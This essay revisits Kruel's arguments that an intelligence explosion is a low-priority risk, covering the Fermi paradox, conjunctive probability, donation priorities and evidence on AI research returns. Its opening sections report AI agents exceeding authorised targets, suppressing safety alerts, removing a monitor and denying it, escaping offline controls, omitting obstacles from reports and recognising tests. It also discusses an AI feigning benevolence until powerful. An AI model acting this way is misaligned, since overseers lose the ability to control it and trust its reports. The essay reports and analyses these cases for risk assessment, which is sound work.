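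These incidents are evidence against the idea that setting a limit is enough to make a system respect it, but they don't show that the agents had unlimited goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to complete an assignment, and nothing in these accounts suggests that any agent set out to gather resources without end. Kruel wanted to limit how much a machine tried to achieve, but these incidents are worrying because they show that a machine can also cause harm by the way it pursues a narrow task.

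Two incidents in October were more relevant to the question about parameters. OpenAI had told one agent not to send messages on the company's chat system, and the agent suppressed safety alerts because it thought the rule covered them too. Another agent removed a safety monitor while copying code, and later wrongly denied it. Neither agent is known to have changed its own goals. But the restriction on messages made the system less safe, because the first agent applied it too broadly. OpenAI said that it didn't "yet have a satisfying explanation" and was testing whether its models tended to avoid monitoring.

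Nobody can tell from these reports how often agents break their limits, because companies publish the failures without the number of tasks that went well. Ten incidents in a thousand tasks would be a much higher failure rate than ten in a billion.

### Gradual arrival and small mistakes

Kruel saw no evidence for a single principle whose discovery would let people "grow superhuman intelligence overnight". He expected people to spend long periods improving expert systems step by step, which are programs that do one kind of task well. He also doubted that anyone could easily combine such programs into one coherent agent. If he was right, people could learn from small mistakes, and they would have to face other risks in the meantime. That gave him a reason to rank AI lower, because people could spend the money on something else first and leave the work on AI for later.

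General-purpose models are a different route from the one Kruel expected, but they did arrive through a series of versions, and people learned from the early failures. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did so 0% of the time.

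A test with no failures doesn't prove that the behaviour has disappeared. A model with a 1% chance of overstepping on each attempt would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of no failures in 300 independent attempts. A company that gave this model a million similar tasks could expect about 10,000 failures.

The lesson also may not apply in other situations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The institute measured a different kind of behaviour, so its result is compatible with OpenAI's. Together, the results suggest that OpenAI fixed one problem, or at least improved the model's performance on one test, without making the model safer in general.

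Learning takes time as well. On 20 September an agent in training got round the controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That was quick enough for this incident, but for a system that thought a hundred times faster than a person, two and a half hours would equal more than ten days of continuous thinking.

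OpenAI noticed other failures much later. In September it published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it disclosed four more incidents, including two critical ones that it had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A company that releases a new model every two months and takes six months to find a serious failure will release three more models before it can learn from that failure.

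Other companies can learn from an incident only if they hear about it. MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki forum. OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking, so the public found out from Reuters.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and cut off their internet access before resuming, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It also improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system that monitors its models' tasks and can stop them. In November, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

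The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of whether it behaved as intended. But OpenAI acknowledges in its safety document, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Infobae adds that it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Both changes make small mistakes harder to learn from, because an incomplete report can hide a mistake and a system that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

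Gradual progress helps most when large failures come after small ones and resemble them. Studying an agent that oversteps clumsily today can teach people about similar agents, but it may teach them less about a capable system that behaves well until it has enough access to do serious damage. Still, researchers in 2026 had real incidents to study, while those in 2011 had to imagine them, so Kruel's reason for waiting was stronger before those incidents.

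### The silent sky

Kruel's last argument came from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a vast universe. He reasoned that if life on Earth is nothing special, even one other technological civilisation in the observable universe might have left visible traces. A paperclip maximiser that consumed whole star systems would be especially easy to see. Since nobody has seen one, he concluded that unfriendly AI might not be the most dangerous existential risk.

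One commenter considered this among the best arguments against paperclip maximisers. Others replied that the paradox applies to any civilisation that spreads through space, whether or not it consists of machines. Perhaps very few planets get as far as Earth has, in which case people might be the first in their region and AI could still be the biggest danger they face.

This disagreement is about the "Great Filter", whatever makes it so unlikely that lifeless matter will become a civilisation that spreads across space. If the filter lies mostly behind humanity, for instance because life rarely begins, the silence is no cause for alarm. If it lies ahead, most civilisations like ours end before they spread. A commenter noted that Earth had taken about four billion years to produce a species capable of space travel, but another answered that this doesn't show how much of the filter is still to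 come.

One commenter put illustrative numbers on the possibilities. He gave a 20% chance that intelligence is common and visible, 5% that it is common but invisible, 5% that it is common but destroys itself, and 70% that it is rare. A silent sky rules out the 20% and is equally compatible with the rest, which add up to 80%. Dividing each remaining figure by 80% makes them add up to 100% again:

| Possibility | Before looking at the sky | After seeing no one |
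|---|---|---|
| Common and visible | 20% | 0% |
| Common but invisible | 5% | 5 ÷ 80 = 6.25% |
| Common but self-destroying | 5% | 5 ÷ 80 = 6.25% |
| Rare | 70% | 70 ÷ 80 = 87.5% |

The probability that civilisations commonly destroy themselves rises by only 1.25 percentage points. Most of the 20% goes to the explanation that intelligence is rare, because that was already the most probable one.

A machine that destroyed its makers' civilisation and then expanded through space belongs in the first row, because it would be visible even though its makers were gone. The third row is for catastrophes that can't be seen from far away, such as a nuclear war or a machine that ruins one planet and goes no further. A commenter compared runaway AI with a physics experiment that destroys everything in a region spreading at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. Astronomers could see the effect on the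 surrounding stars and haven't, so they can infer that such accidents aren't common.

Silence is therefore evidence that runaway machines are not common elsewhere. Whether it says anything about the risk on Earth depends on how many other civilisations have ever been in a position to build one. Let *N* be the average number that would be expected within view, and *p* the share that go on to produce a visible runaway machine. If the civilisations are independent and arise at random, then:

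> chance of seeing no runaway machine = e^(−N·p)

| Expected number of other civilisations (N) | Chance of silence if p is 1% | Chance of silence if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 99% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | practically zero |

Suppose someone considers the two values of *p* equally likely. If *N* is 0.01, silence lowers the probability of the higher value only slightly, from 50% to 49.9%, because almost nobody was out there to build a machine in either case. If *N* is 1, the probability falls to 38%. If *N* is 1,000, silence would be very surprising even at the lower value, so the more natural conclusion is that there were never that many civilisations.

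By the commenter's figures, intelligence is probably rare, so the row with few civilisations is the most relevant. In that case, silence gives people little reason to change their estimate of the danger from their own machines.

The commenter also acknowledged a selection effect. If a runaway machine had reached Earth long ago, people might never have evolved. Only those in places the machines hadn't reached could observe the silence, so it is weaker evidence than it seems.

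Kruel's conclusion gets more support from the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like themselves exist. Many more such observers would exist if intelligence were common, so applying the principle to the example removes the "rare" row. That leaves a 50% chance that aliens are common but invisible and a 50% chance that civilisations usually destroy themselves quietly. Anyone who accepted this would have reason to worry more about quiet catastrophes than about an expanding machine. But the commenter thought the same principle would also make people confident that they were living in a computer simulation, probably one of a vast number. The silence they observed would then be very weak evidence about what usually happens to civilisations outside the simulation.

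## Whether the risk deserves the next donation, 2003–2021

Kruel's arguments about discovery, resources and motive are reasons to doubt that an AI catastrophe will happen. People who wanted donors to put this risk first could accept some of that doubt, because their case depended heavily on how much a catastrophe would destroy.

### The case for putting it first

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to estimate how many lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. He also assumed that an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computing operations a second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ a second.

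> people alive at once = 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each simulated person lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. A reader who doubts that a simulation can be a person can use Bostrom's lower estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star and still gives a loss of more than 10¹³ lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should put all their efforts into reducing existential risk, even though these figures seem to call for the fastest possible technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people could realistically bring settlement forward only by years or decades, so whether it happens matters far more than when. If the future would last a billion years, raising the chance that it happens by one percentage point is worth ten million years of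 it. Thorstad later disputed Bostrom's conclusion.

The conclusion is weaker for someone who cares only about people who are alive now or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives. Bostrom thought this would make existential risk very important without making it dominate every other cause, such as poverty or disease. If some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space, they would have a reason to want technology to arrive quickly as well as safely.

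Bostrom's argument supports giving to reduce existential risks over other causes, but it doesn't support choosing AI over nuclear war or engineered diseases. If two catastrophes would destroy the same future, the size of that future cancels out when a donor compares them.

In a short brief for the Singularity Institute, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) made the case for focusing on AI risk in particular. They argued that a superintelligent AI could be dangerous without hating anyone, because it might have other uses for the resources that keep people alive. It might also pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful. They expected the software to be harder to develop than the hardware, so when someone finally wrote the right program, there might already be enough computers to run many fast copies of it. AI could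 then reach superintelligence before anyone had developed adequate safeguards.

They didn't claim to know when this would happen, but thought the stakes justified preparing for the possibility that it was only decades away. They recommended starting with work whose benefits would build up over time, such as studying how a machine could keep its goals stable while it rewrote itself. They also said the Institute was too small to do all the necessary research. These points concern tractability and neglectedness, but in the brief they didn't estimate how much risk a given sum would remove, and they invited readers to send in cost-benefit analyses.

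In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) reviewed the evidence for three claims: that there is a substantial chance people will create human-level AI before 2100, that if they do, there is a good chance an intelligence explosion will follow, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. None of these claims is about how AI compares with other risks.

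### What Kruel's 1% refers to

Kruel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* doesn't compare AI with any other risk. The commenter who suggested the title took Kruel to mean that the explosion was further from being solved than other risks, because less work had been done on it and it was less solvable. But neglect raises a problem's priority, while low tractability lowers it. The commenter also noted that the new title wouldn't rule out donating to the Institute.

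The 1% figure comes from the comparison of intelligence with evolution in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. Kruel doubted that intelligence had a large enough advantage to justify a clearly higher probability, but gave no estimate of his own.

Bostrom had instead used the same figure as a minimum. He considered the chance of a singularity or a breakthrough in life extension within the lifetimes of people now alive, to decide whether they might see the settlement of space. He argued that technological forecasts have such a poor record that nobody could confidently put that chance below about 1%. Both writers were reasoning from ignorance. Ignorance justifies distrusting a very low probability as much as a high one, so Kruel still needed a positive reason to think an explosion improbable.

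### The conjunctive argument

He tried to supply one in two other posts. *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* (2011) responds to a draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter. They compared an explosion to the evolution of eyes and the emergence of markets, which can come about in many ways, and warned that people underestimate the chance of such events. Their argument is disjunctive, meaning its conclusion holds if any one of several routes is open.

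Kruel replied with an example about a shopper called Mary. She will buy something if she is hungry, if she is thirsty or if she needs a coffee machine, which makes a purchase look likely. But she also needs money, and the supermarket has to be open. If there is only a 20% chance that it is open, the chance of a purchase can't exceed 20%, however many things she might want. Kruel thought that the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "explosive recursive self-improvement" involved many hidden requirements of this kind. The argument for an explosion was therefore conjunctive, meaning that several premises all had to be true.

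Both sides could have cited the same 1974 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. The draft cites it for the finding that people underestimate the probability of disjunctive events, but the paper also reports that people overestimate the probability of conjunctive ones, such as every step of a long plan succeeding.

Four months later, in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012), Kruel listed his requirements for an explosion:

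- **P1.** Fast recursive self-improvement is logically possible.
- **P1.b.** Running a simple algorithm quickly is enough to outsmart and overpower humanity.
- **P2.** Fast recursive self-improvement is physically possible.
- **P3.** It is economically feasible.
- **P3.b.** A general AI can create or acquire the resources, technology or help that it needs.
- **P4.** Dangerous self-improvement is the default outcome of creating a general AI.
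- **P5.** People will develop general AI quickly.

He gave no probabilities, but the structure of the argument is easy to test with assumed values. If the seven premises are independent and each has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.7⁷, or about 8%. At 90% each, it is about 48%. For the result to be as low as 1%, each premise would need only about a 52% chance, including the premise that fast self-improvement is logically possible.

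Kruel argued for most of the premises. For P3, he pointed out that half a gram of antimatter could match the Hiroshima bomb, but that producing it would take two billion years. The comparison shows why P3 is a separate question from P2, since a weapon can be physically possible but impractical to build. It gives no reason to think that self-improvement is as impractical as producing antimatter.

For P1.b, Kruel imagined sending 100 leading scientists and military strategists back in time to defeat the Roman empire. They would know far more than the Romans, but even with machine guns, they would eventually run out of ammunition and have no factories to make more. One commenter replied that a few hundred Spaniards had brought down the Aztec empire. Kruel answered that the Spaniards had local allies and that conquering the rest of the region took over a hundred years. Others pointed out that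 a machine might do thousands of years' worth of thinking in that time. But Kruel's point about physical delay still applies, because the machine would need factories as well as ideas, unless a company supplied them.

Kruel's argument about P3.b was new. To keep its goals while improving itself, a machine has to predict what its improved versions will do. If it can do this, he asked, why couldn't its creators use the same method to predict what the machine will do? They would then notice a plan to take over the world before the machine could carry it out.

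A commenter called gwern replied that he couldn't predict the next move of his own chess program, and that harmful code can look innocent. Another commenter thought programmers could inspect the machine's goals and plans directly, because they would need to do so to get it working. A third answered that most large software projects are too messy for that. Kruel also assumed that a machine wouldn't improve itself without a guarantee that its goals would survive. A machine might take the risk, as people do when they train a successor to an AI system they don't fully understand.

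### How a list can make a claim look unlikely

Gwern also objected to multiplying the premises' probabilities. He said one premise already implied P2, and Kruel admitted that he had counted some probabilities twice. Anything economically feasible is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible, so someone who accepts P3 has already accepted P1 and P2. Leaving out P1 and P2 changes the result considerably.

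| Chance of each premise | All seven true | Five true, without P1 and P2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 3% |
| 70% | 8% | 17% |
| 90% | 48% | 59% |
| 95% | 70% | 77% |

The remaining five premises may not be independent either. If a simple algorithm were enough to overpower humanity, for example, it could presumably also acquire resources. The correct method is to estimate each premise's probability assuming the earlier ones are true. In the extreme case, where the premises are all true or all false together and each has a 70% chance, the chance that they are all true is also 70%.

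Gwern also complained that some of the premises aren't necessary. An explosion might start from a complicated system instead of a simple algorithm. It might follow decades of slow development, and it might happen even if most general AI systems never improved themselves. Multiplying in the probability of an unnecessary premise makes the estimate too low. Kruel answered that his list also left out premises that an explosion does need, such as the ability of each generation to cope with its own complexity.

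A commenter on the 2011 post called the contrast between conjunctive and disjunctive events a false dichotomy, because anyone can write the same claim in either logical form. Suppose Mary will buy something if she has money, the shop is open, and she is hungry, thirsty or in need of a coffee machine. If the first two conditions each have a 90% chance of being met, and each of the three needs has an independent 50% chance, the chance of a purchase is about 71%. If someone lists only money, opening hours and hunger, the estimate falls to about 41%, because hunger has become a requirement instead of one of three possible reasons to buy.

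Yudkowsky later used the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making a claim look improbable by dividing it into many stages. He thought people who do this tend to forget that passing the early stages makes the later ones more likely, avoid probabilities close to 100%, and overlook other routes to the same result. His example was from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but a candidate who has survived several stages probably has an advantage that will help him survive the next.

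The same habit can affect any long list, and one commenter on Kruel's 2011 post showed how much the result depends on who writes it. He drew up four conditions and gave the first three at least a 98% chance each. He said the fourth was the one the Institute was trying to deal with. A long list helps find the premise people disagree about, but the final probability is only as reliable as the estimate for that premise.

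### Carlsmith's six premises

People who worry about AI have used the method too. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He broke the argument for one kind of catastrophe into six premises. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, which avoids Kruel's double-counting.

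| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
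| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| They end up permanently disempowering almost all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. By 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes are enough to double the product, such as raising both of the 40% figures to 57%. The multiple-stage fallacy may therefore still be a problem for him, because someone who sets the probability slightly too low at every stage ends up with a total that is much too low.

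None of the six premises requires an intelligence explosion, although without one, people would probably have more time to prevent the later stages. Carlsmith's estimate also shows that a risk can depend on several premises all being true and still not be a low priority, since a 5% chance of losing humanity's future is large by most standards.

### Small probabilities and vast stakes

Kruel also distrusted any argument based on multiplying a small probability by an enormous stake. The standard illustration is "Pascal's mugging", Yudkowsky's thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to harm an astronomical number of people unless you give him five dollars. He is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a number large enough to outweigh your doubt. If you think there is one chance in 10²⁰ that he is honest and he threatens 10³⁰ people, paying him saves ten billion people on average.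 Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than pay.

Kruel thought many people felt the same way about donating to reduce AI risk. He knew of no argument that paying the mugger was irrational for someone who maximised expected value. He even accepted that, by this standard, concentrating on AI might well be right if there were no other existential risks. One commenter replied that a bounded utility function solves the problem. If the value of saving more people levels off at some maximum, the mugger can't win by naming a larger number. But near that maximum, saving a trillion more people counts for almost nothing.

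Kruel quoted a more practical answer from the mathematician John Baez, who said he would rather put $100,000 into his retirement account than give it to charity. Baez thought that averages are a good guide for small, repeated bets, but that caution may be wise when the stakes are high and there is only one chance. Caution can also favour work on AI. A commenter argued that humanity has only one habitable planet, so it should be especially careful with anything that might destroy it.

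The chance of a catastrophe may be several per cent, but the chance that a particular donation prevents it is tiny, as it is for any large problem. In the invented example of risk B, an extra billion dollars lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. If every dollar has the same effect, 1,000 dollars lowers it by five in ten billion. With eight billion people alive, that saves four lives on average, not counting future people.

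Most people wouldn't call that a mugging, because a million similar donations would measurably reduce the risk. But if the extra billion achieved a thousandth as much, saving one life would cost $250,000, and a donor who counted only people now alive could do far more good by paying for malaria treatment. To justify giving to AI work, the donor would then have to count the vast future population Bostrom describes. So the tractability of the risk mostly determines whether the argument depends on astronomical stakes.

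Kruel's deeper complaint was about where the probabilities came from. One commenter on his 2012 post guessed that unfriendly AI had perhaps a 50% chance of seriously damaging or destroying civilisation within a few centuries if nobody did much to prevent it. The commenter said he would be shaking people and shouting at them if an asteroid were that likely to hit the Earth. Kruel agreed that a 50% chance would justify spending a large share of the world's resources on preventing it, but he objected to treating a lack of evidence as a 50% chance and then multiplying it by an enormous loss.

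Kruel had made a similar point in 2011, using the example of a particle accelerator. If nobody had studied the safety of such machines and a blogger argued convincingly that one might destroy the universe, he might put the chance at 20%, which would be wrong by many orders of magnitude. A commenter replied that 20% could be a reasonable starting estimate if about one in five such arguments identified a real problem, and that the sensible response would be to pay someone to study the risk.

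Kruel didn't entirely disagree, since he wrote that sound arguments were enough to demand "further attention and research, but not much more". In 2010 the Institute said that its work consisted of research, education and conferences. By his own standard, he could support some of this work, but he objected to the claim that donors should give to the Institute before anything else.

### Karnofsky and the choice of charity

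In his 2011 post on conjunctive arguments, Kruel illustrated tractability with two risks, one with a 70% chance of killing everyone and the other with a 10% chance. If the chance of solving the more likely problem is one in 10,000 and the chance of solving the other is one in ten, working on the less likely one removes about 140 times as much risk. His 2012 post has a less extreme example, with probabilities of 60% and 10%. There, the more likely risk should come first only if the chance of solving it is more than a sixth of the chance of solving the other.

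This is Kruel's best argument for a low ranking, and it would hold even if an explosion were very probable. He didn't show that the actual figures resembled those in his examples. A commenter pointed out that a friendly superintelligence could protect people from many other dangers, and Yudkowsky and colleagues made the same point about nuclear weapons and disease. If they were right, success with AI would be worth more than just removing the risk from AI.

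Kruel then added four premises that he thought had to be true for the Institute to be a worthwhile charity. It had to be able to solve the problem of friendly AI (P6) without making dangerous AI easier to build (P7) or causing an even worse outcome (P8), such as an almost friendly machine that kept people alive in misery. Supporting the Institute also had to make sense at that time (P9). P7 and P8 are important because they allow for the possibility that a donation does harm. But it is a mistake to treat all four premises as simply true or false, because a charity can fail to solve a problem and still reduce it enough to be the best use of the money.

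For P9, Kruel cited Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky thought that developing knowledge for the very distant future was probably a waste of time, because by then someone would have built a tool that could produce it far more efficiently. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is an edited transcript of a phone call in which Karnofsky asked Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the Institute, whether it had produced any papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said he knew little about its research output. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem, which AI developers he had talked to weren't always aware of.

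In May 2012 Karnofsky explained in a post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, why he didn't recommend donating to the Institute. He doubted its achievements and its ability to carry out its mission, and he disagreed with its approach. He argued that a team that gave an extremely powerful machine a goal it believed was safe would be risking everything on having made no mistake. He thought the Institute had neglected a safer possibility, a "tool" that works out the options and leaves people to choose, as a map program suggests routes to a driver. Like Kruel, he thought the Institute's scenario depended on many specific things all being true.

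The point about tools has held up only in part. The first popular chatbots, much like the tools he described, answered questions and left people to act on the answers. Companies later turned the same kind of model into agents that carry out tasks themselves, so having a safer design didn't ensure that people would keep to it.

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, and he made AI risk one of its priorities. He saw at least a 10% chance that AI would become "transformative" within 20 years, meaning that it would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This category is much broader than an intelligence explosion. He also thought that few funders were working on the risks and that researchers could already do useful work. These reasons match the three factors of scale, neglectedness and tractability, and they don't depend on a tiny probability.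 His old objection about timing had also lost much of its force, because the work might be needed within 20 years rather than in the very distant future.

Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 that year to the Institute, by then renamed MIRI, but said it had strong reservations about MIRI's technical research. Karnofsky had changed his mind much more about the priority of the risk than about the charity.

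## Evidence on whether AI research speeds itself up, 2020–2026

Kruel doubted that a machine's ability would keep up with the growing difficulty of its research, but in 2011 neither he nor his critics had figures for either. Economists and AI researchers have since tried to estimate both, using evidence from older industries and from inside the AI companies.

### Thorstad's growth objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest sceptical argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he sees no good reason to expect their intelligence to then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He gives five grounds for doubt.

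Thorstad begins by arguing that claims of explosive growth need extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, a system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and arrived at an infinite population in 2026. By 2019, the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a good reason to ask what drives a trend before extrapolating it. It counts for less against an explosion as Chan and colleagues define one, since that requires only enough growth to compress some years of progress into months.

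His main evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people catch the easy fish first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

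For computer chips, Thorstad cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but by the end each doubling required about eighteen times as much research as at the start.

These figures show that problems get harder, but not that r, the returns to research, is below 1. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. That is about five doublings of the transistor count for each doubling of research effort, so r is about 5. This figure is too high for software, because chip companies' research spending covers equipment as well as people, and Chan and colleagues note that r is lower when only labour grows. Still, in Thorstad's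 best example of a field running out of easy ideas, progress would have accelerated if research effort had risen in proportion to the number of transistors.

He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Likewise, an AI system that did nine-tenths of a research project instantly and left the rest to people would make the project ten times faster. A better AI system wouldn't speed it up further until it could do some of the remaining tenth.

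Physical limits are another obstacle. Packing more transistors into a chip makes it draw more power and run hotter, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Nobody in this dispute thinks growth can continue forever, so what matters is how far away the limits are. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. The comparison is loose because people and language models learn different things, but it suggests that software could improve a lot even if chips cannot.

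Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. Transistor counts rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers' intelligence grew as much.

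The objection depends on the scale of measurement, as Chalmers had warned. Each additional 400 points of lead in chess rating multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither scale measures how much better the program has become at designing its successor, and the argument for an explosion depends on that improvement.

Thorstad is more convincing about Chalmers's own evidence, the gap between Turing and an average person. He points out that the example comes from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. The example also doesn't separate intelligence from design skill, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers.

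### Estimates of the returns to research

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for AI itself by comparing the progress of three subfields with the number of people who published papers in them. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, all above 1, the level above which AI-driven progress would accelerate. The 90% intervals were wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last was entirely above 1.

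The table shows how much this uncertainty matters if AI does all the research, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and compute never runs short. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
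|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 3.1 times as long | over 14,000 years |
| 0.73 | 1.3 times as long | 16 years |
| 1 | the same | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2 years 4 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times as long | 15 months |
| 3.21 | 0.62 times as long | a year |

Chan and colleagues did a similar calculation using the averages of the three central estimates and found that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. They started from today's pace, so they left out any jump in pace when millions of AI researchers first start work.

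The average for λ, the exponent that describes how well researchers work in parallel, looks odd. At 1.40, it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Most economists expect doubling the number of researchers to less than double the rate of progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work. A possible explanation is that the companies were also buying far more computers in those years, and the computers' contribution was counted as the researchers'. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take just under two years instead of 17 months.

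Chan and colleagues acknowledge that growing compute probably pushed the estimates of r up. They also say r might be higher than the estimates, because most studies ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and because a better AI researcher may be worth more than several mediocre ones. Nobody has tested these growth models on anything that grew much faster than a few per cent a year.

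Another limitation of the studies is that they measure how much computing it takes to train a model of a given ability, while the number of AI systems a company can use as researchers depends on how much computing it takes to run them. The price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware. If software improvements alone sustained the 9-fold rate, a company could multiply its AI workforce a hundredfold in about two years without buying more computers, whereas the population of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

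Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied the same question for Forethought in 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites their report among those finding that software progress doesn't accelerate by itself while the research workforce stays fixed. Any acceleration would have to come from AI joining the workforce, and MacAskill and Moorhouse thought there was a roughly even chance that this would be enough. That seems a fair reading of estimates with a middle above 1 and a lower end well below it.

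### Why a fixed stock of computers can stop the loop

Chan and colleagues calculated their figure of millions of AI researchers from two numbers. OpenAI has enough computers to generate about ten trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do research work that takes a person a day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the second number is off by a factor of ten in either direction.

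AI systems doing research would still need computers to test their ideas. Suppose a company can run 100 large experiments a year, and one in ten leads to an improvement. It then replaces its thousand researchers with a million AI systems but buys no more computers for experiments. The AI systems will choose better experiments, but even if every one succeeds, the company gets 100 improvements a year instead of ten. After that, adding researchers helps only if they find bigger improvements or learn more from each test.

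More efficient software may not let a company run more informative experiments. Suppose a company with enough computing for 100 experiments halves the computing it needs to train a given model. It could now run 200 experiments of the old size, but it will probably also use the saving to train a more ambitious flagship model. If experiments are informative only at close to the flagship's scale, each one has to grow too, and the company can again run only 100.

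Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let *C* be the compute for experiments and *L* the labour, and give them equal weight:

> research effort = (½·C^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *C* times *L*. In the table, *C* stays at 1 and only labour increases.

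| Labour | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 2 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

When σ is 0.5, multiplying labour by a million doesn't quite double research effort. The problems keep getting harder while effort barely rises, so progress slows. When σ is 0.1, even unlimited labour would raise research effort by only 8%. When σ is 2, labour can do most of what compute did, and the loop can continue if r is high enough.

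Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ. They collected 27 observations of wages, staff numbers and the cost of computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The price of computing fell sharply relative to wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest they could easily substitute compute for staff.

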